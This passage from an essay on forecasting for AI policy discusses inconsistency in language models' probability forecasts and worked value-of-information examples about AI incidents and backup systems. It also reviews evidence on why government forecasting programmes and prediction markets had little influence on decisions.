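Once a tree exists, a model can forecast every question on it, but its answers may be inconsistent. Suppose a model is asked about the British readiness verdict in four separate sessions. It gives a 10% chance of a "ready" verdict, a 20% chance that the Act will be in force, a 30% chance of "ready" if the Act is in force and an 8% chance if it is not. The last three numbers imply that the chance of "ready" is $0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.08$, or 12.4%, instead of 10%.

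In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) looked for contradictions like this in 15 models' forecasts of share price movements. In one particularly bad case, a model gave a 40% chance that a share's return would fall in one range and a 38.33% chance that it would fall in the adjacent range. It gave 81.67% for the two ranges combined, although the separate chances add up to 78.33%, so someone who could bet at those odds would profit whatever happened.

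The researchers measured inconsistency by the largest guaranteed profit, which ranged from about 0.2% of the amount staked for the best model to 20% for the worst. More consistent models tended to be more accurate, though the models differed much less in accuracy. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model that was certain every safeguard would fail could be perfectly consistent. Contradictions became worse when questions linked two shares or several days, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase them tenfold. Readiness questions have many such links, for example between a law, the regulator's staff and the tests they carry out.

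Other findings are mixed. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models correctly handle sets of outcomes where only one can happen, or where one outcome includes another. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews earlier work and describes substantial contradictions even in models that reason at length before answering. It also reports that training a model on real outcomes reduced these contradictions. Models may handle simple relationships well but struggle when many questions are connected.

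When two forecasts contradict each other, it is hard to tell which one to change. Suppose a model gives a politician a 30% chance of winning a party's nomination and a 35% chance of becoming president as its nominee. Setting both to 30% or both to 35% would remove the contradiction, but could make the better forecast less accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) recommends comparing the evidence and reasoning behind the two forecasts instead of adjusting the numbers alone.

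*Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a FutureSearch tool that forecasts an outcome with and without a condition in a single run. The company says this keeps the two forecasts coherent, which is plausible, but the page gives only examples and no test. FutureSearch also says that if the two forecasts are nearly the same, the condition has no bearing on the outcome, but this shows only that the model's forecast doesn't depend on the condition. For decisions, the company offers a separate tool that forecasts what would happen if someone chose a particular option.

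### A fair contest with expert interviews

Nobody seems to have compared models' sub-questions directly with those from expert interviews. The comparison would need a new ultimate question, because a model may have read the published interview study. Researchers could interview a dozen experts for an hour each, and run a model a dozen times after giving it good background reading. They could add a third set of questions taken from existing forecasting platforms. The same people would then turn all the ideas into full questions with similar deadlines, since otherwise one set could score higher just because it was better worded, as in the Louvre example.

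All three sets would go through the same filter. Forecasters who didn't know where each question came from would then estimate its VOI. The researchers should recruit many more forecasters than the interview study did, including both optimists and pessimists. Some questions should resolve within a year, so the researchers can check whether forecasters changed their forecasts in response to the answers as much as they had expected to.

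Coverage should be measured separately, because a model could write the ten most informative questions and still miss an entire branch. The researchers could interview a second group of experts and count how many of their ideas appeared on the model's list and how many on the first group's list. No list would contain everything, but the overlap between the two groups would show how much coverage to reasonably expect. Each expert should answer before seeing the model's list.

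If the model did nearly as well, a team could hold only a few interviews and spend the savings on more forecasters to rate the questions.

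## Informative questions and useful ones

Forecasters learn the most from questions whose answers change their beliefs, but officials also need answers that would change what they do. A good question can do both, though an answer can teach a forecaster a lot without giving a minister any reason to act differently.

So far, value of information has meant the expected change in someone's beliefs. In economics, it means the expected gain from choosing after learning the answer instead of before, measured in money or whatever else the person choosing cares about.

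### What an answer is worth

Now let $U$ be the event that an AI incident shuts down an essential service in 2030, a bad event to which a government gives a 10% chance. The sub-question $c$ is whether testers will get round a leading model's safeguards by the end of 2028, and the chance of a "yes" is 20%. A "yes" would raise the probability of the incident to 30%, and a "no" would lower it to 5%. These are the same probabilities as in the earlier example of the Act, so the answer should again remove about 14% of the uncertainty.

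Suppose a backup system costs the government £10 million and would prevent a loss of £60 million if the incident happened. Without the answer, the backup would save $0.10 \times 60$, or £6 million on average, so it isn't worth buying. After a "yes", it would save £18 million on average, £8 million more than it costs. After a "no", it would save only £3 million on average, so it still wouldn't be worth buying. Since a "yes" has a 20% chance, the government should pay at most $0.20 \times 8$, or £1.6 million, to learn the answer.

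If the backup cost £20 million, even a "yes" wouldn't justify buying it. The answer would then be worth nothing, although it would be just as informative.

| Cost of the backup | Without the answer | After a "yes" | After a "no" | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2 million | Buy | Buy | Buy | £0 |
| £5 million | Buy | Buy | Don't buy | £1.6 million |
| £10 million | Don't buy | Buy | Don't buy | £1.6 million |
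| £20 million | Don't buy | Don't buy | Don't buy | £0 |

For a safeguard that costs $C$ and prevents a loss of $L$, the value of the answer is

$$P(c)\max\big(0,\,L\,P(U|c)-C\big)+P(\text{not }c)\max\big(0,\,L\,P(U|\text{not }c)-C\big)-\max\big(0,\,L\,P(U)-C\big).$$

The backup is worth buying when the probability of $U$ is above the break-even point, $C/L$, which is about 17% if the backup costs £10 million and 33% if it costs £20 million. An answer is useful only if it could move the forecast across that point. A rise from 10% to 30% would justify buying the backup at £10 million but not at £20 million.

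A less informative question can therefore be more useful. Suppose another event has only a 2% chance of happening but would raise the probability of the incident to 60%. Learning whether it will happen should remove about 5% of the uncertainty. But if the backup costs £20 million, this answer is worth £320,000, while the answer about the safeguards is worth nothing.

The answer also has to come in time. If the backup takes two years to install and has to work from January 2030, the government must order it by January 2028. An answer at the end of 2028 would be too late, but a forecast made in 2027 could still help. If forecasters raised their estimate of the chance of a "yes" from 20% to 50%, and their conditional forecasts stayed the same, their probability of the incident would rise to 17.5%, which is just enough to justify the order.

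### Who is asking, and what they can still do

The same answer can be worth £1.6 million to a government and nothing to the company whose model is being tested. Suppose the company could buy the backup for £10 million, but an incident would cost it only £20 million in compensation and lost business because other people would bear the rest of the loss. Even after a "yes", the backup would save the company only £6 million on average, which is less than its price, so the company still wouldn't buy it. If a law made the company liable for more than about £33 million, the answer could change its decision.

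People also have different options for acting on the same answer. This invented table shows what Parliament and an AI developer could each do in 2027 with the answers to four sub-questions about readiness.

| Sub-question | Parliament | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Will an Act let a public body forbid AI releases by the end of 2028? | Little, because the decision is its own | Start preparing the evidence a regulator would want |
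| Will the five largest developers all publish outside evaluations of their 2027 models? | Require evaluations if they won't | Little, unless it wants to match its rivals |
| Will testers get round the safeguards of the developer's next model within 100 hours? | Little, because no law could pass before the release | Delay the release or remove the riskiest features |
| Will unemployment among office workers double by 2029? | Extend unemployment benefit | Little |

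The question about the Act was the most informative of the three compared earlier, yet it is nearly useless to Parliament. Members would learn more from asking what would happen if they passed it. In *Forecasting in Policymaking*, Spokojny (2022) recommends that forecasters estimate how likely each policy option is to succeed, compared with doing nothing. Officials would then have to state a goal that someone could later check. Spokojny also warns that this would involve forecasters in political fights, and that nobody has rigorously studied how well it works. Forecasters would also have to estimate the Act's effects, which ordinary conditional forecasts don't show.

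An emergency planner might find none of these four questions useful. Juliette Kayyem, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, argued at a conference in June that planners should assume disasters will happen and judge themselves by how much harm they avoid. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026), her example was the difference between 100,000 deaths and 4,000. A forecast of how many days hospitals would be without power would help such a planner more than the probability of an incident, because the number of days determines how much fuel to store.

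Sub-questions about AGI may become easier to forecast as it gets closer. Someone who runs annual AI forecasting surveys expected this in a reply to the 2026 essay *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, because forecasters would have better trends to extrapolate. But people will also have fewer options as AGI gets closer. Parliament could act on a rough forecast in 2027, while a much better one in the month before AGI might leave it time only to issue a warning.

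### Do officials use the forecasts?

American intelligence agencies have paid for a lot of forecasting research. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) lists 14 government programmes since 1994, of which 11 had ended. Many were research projects, so their ending doesn't necessarily mean they failed. One was a market in geopolitical events that closed in 2003, the year it started, because of controversy over betting on national security.

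The best evidence about whether forecasts get used comes from a classified prediction market that intelligence agencies ran from 2010 to 2020. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts on it, and researchers later found these more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022), Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 national security professionals to find out why the market had so little influence. One interviewee estimated that finished intelligence reports had cited it only 10 to 20 times in total. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to include forecasts from polls like the Good Judgment Project's in a finished report.

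Analysts may have looked at the forecasts without citing them, so the number of citations could understate their influence. The number could also overstate their influence, because a report can cite a forecast that changes nobody's decision.

The United Kingdom has closed its internal forecasting market, according to *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, a 2026 essay by a former Treasury official who now runs the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation. The market was apparently Cosmic Bazaar, the platform that Ciocca and colleagues had held up as a success in 2022. Microsoft, Google and Goldman Sachs also tried prediction markets, and most organisations that tried them stopped, according to Paal in *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making*.

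*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, an essay by a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and found no demonstrably better decisions as a result. In the comments, the head of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that forecasting research had informed some very important decisions, but that much of the evidence was confidential. The institute shows its case studies mainly to its funders and asks them to assess the impact.

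The forecasts may well have improved those decisions, but outsiders can't check. Even a public statement that a forecast "informed" a decision wouldn't show that the official would otherwise have chosen differently. Another commenter, who is involved in a platform for forecasting the results of social science research, knew of no randomised trials and was working on one. Until such trials have results, most published numbers will measure activity. For example, *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* counts 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions.

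### Why good forecasts go unused

The simplest explanation is that forecasters have been answering the wrong questions. The intelligence tournaments favoured questions that were easy to resolve, so the Federation of American Scientists proposes that the officials who will use the forecasts help write future questions. One of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees thought that forecasting tools were designed to make intelligence "more accurate rather than more useful". Another said that most high-stakes decisions don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%.

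That is true whenever both probabilities are on the same side of the break-even point. A government that could buy the backup for £10 million should buy it at either probability. If the backup cost £18 million, the break-even point would be 30%, so the government should buy it at 40% but not at 20%. Samotin and colleagues also cite experiments in which fine differences in probability affected national security professionals' decisions. The interviewee may have been right about the questions on the market, but not about forecasts in general.

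The Swift Centre's head goes further and says that senior officials often don't know which risks they should be looking at. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* makes a similar point, that forecasting is a good way to answer questions but can't show which ones matter. Issue trees and expert interviews could help identify those questions, provided someone checks whether the questions they produce are relevant to a decision. The Swift Centre's head has an interest in the argument, since his organisation runs workshops for officials and he complains that funders prefer research and platforms.

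Officials may also receive forecasts in a form they can't use. In the former Treasury official's experience, a minister's private office would probably send back a document containing a bare percentage as too technical. The RAND Forecasting Initiative found that some analysts like the details of individual questions, while senior decision-makers want the big picture. But only two of the 25 interviewees mentioned that the tools were hard to use, and only two mentioned a lack of transparency. When the researchers asked directly what should accompany a forecast, most wanted to know how it had been produced, and several wanted to know who the forecasters were. Format therefore seems to matter, though probably less than whether anyone wants the forecast at all.

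There is much less evidence about timing. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* recommends briefing officials in step with their planning cycles, and the Federation of American Scientists wants a way to write questions quickly in a crisis. Both proposals are sensible, but neither shows that officials ignored earlier programmes because the forecasts came too late. Timing also wasn't among the five explanations that Samotin and colleagues set out to test, so their percentages can't show how much it mattered.

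Weak incentives are the explanation with the most support. Fifteen of the interviewees mentioned bureaucratic politics, 14 mentioned a lack of interest in numerical probabilities, and 12 mentioned doubts or ignorance about how well the tools worked. Some said that a public record of forecasts could embarrass managers, or that a market that counts everyone's view equally threatens higher-ranking people. Philip Tetlock told the June conference that famous experts can at best tie with others in a forecasting contest and more often risk losing status.

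The history of the prediction market fits this explanation, because no one's job depended on getting its forecasts used. The National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range assessments, took the market over for a time and then handed it back to the research agency that had developed it. The agency decided that running a permanent service was outside its remit, and the funding ran out in 2020.

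However, the counts of 15, 14 and 12 are too close to rank. The researchers' main question was how to make new forecasting programmes permanent, and they inferred the obstacles from the suggestions, so a proposal to find a senior sponsor could count as evidence of a lack of interest. They also found most of the interviewees through forecasting projects or their own research, so analysts who had never heard of the market were underrepresented.

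Pride or distrust may also play a part. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of more than 100 books and articles, describes an experiment in which forecasters received good advice from an algorithm. Those with national security experience were more likely to ignore the advice and made less accurate forecasts than those without it.

These explanations can reinforce each other. If most of the questions had no bearing on a decision, analysts had little reason to risk their reputations by citing the forecasts. In that case, better incentives would lead analysts to cite forecasts more often but wouldn't improve decisions. Three in five interviewees wanted to require analysts to mention relevant crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement, but one warned that this would encourage box-ticking.

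Stebbins and colleagues recommend adding forecasts to the methods that analysts already use, which would probably meet less resistance than requiring forecasts. But *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) found that those methods had received little systematic evaluation. Adding forecasts to them might get the forecasts read without showing that the forecasts help.

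A lack of money or staff time doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. A Norwegian defence research institute ran a three-year tournament with 240 questions using less than half of one researcher's annual work, and Paal reports that writing the questions took up most of that time. A commenter on *Why forecasting fails decision makers* thought that spending much more than $100,000 on a single forecast does little to improve it but makes an organisation feel more obliged to believe it.

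A team could save some of that effort by asking the official, before anyone writes a question, what they would do if the forecast were 10% and if it were 50%. If the plans are the same, the question may still help forecasters understand the issue, but it won't help that official choose. If the plans differ, the official can write down the probability at which they would switch. Researchers could then give the forecast to a randomly chosen group of officials before they decide and to the others only afterwards, and compare what the two groups did.
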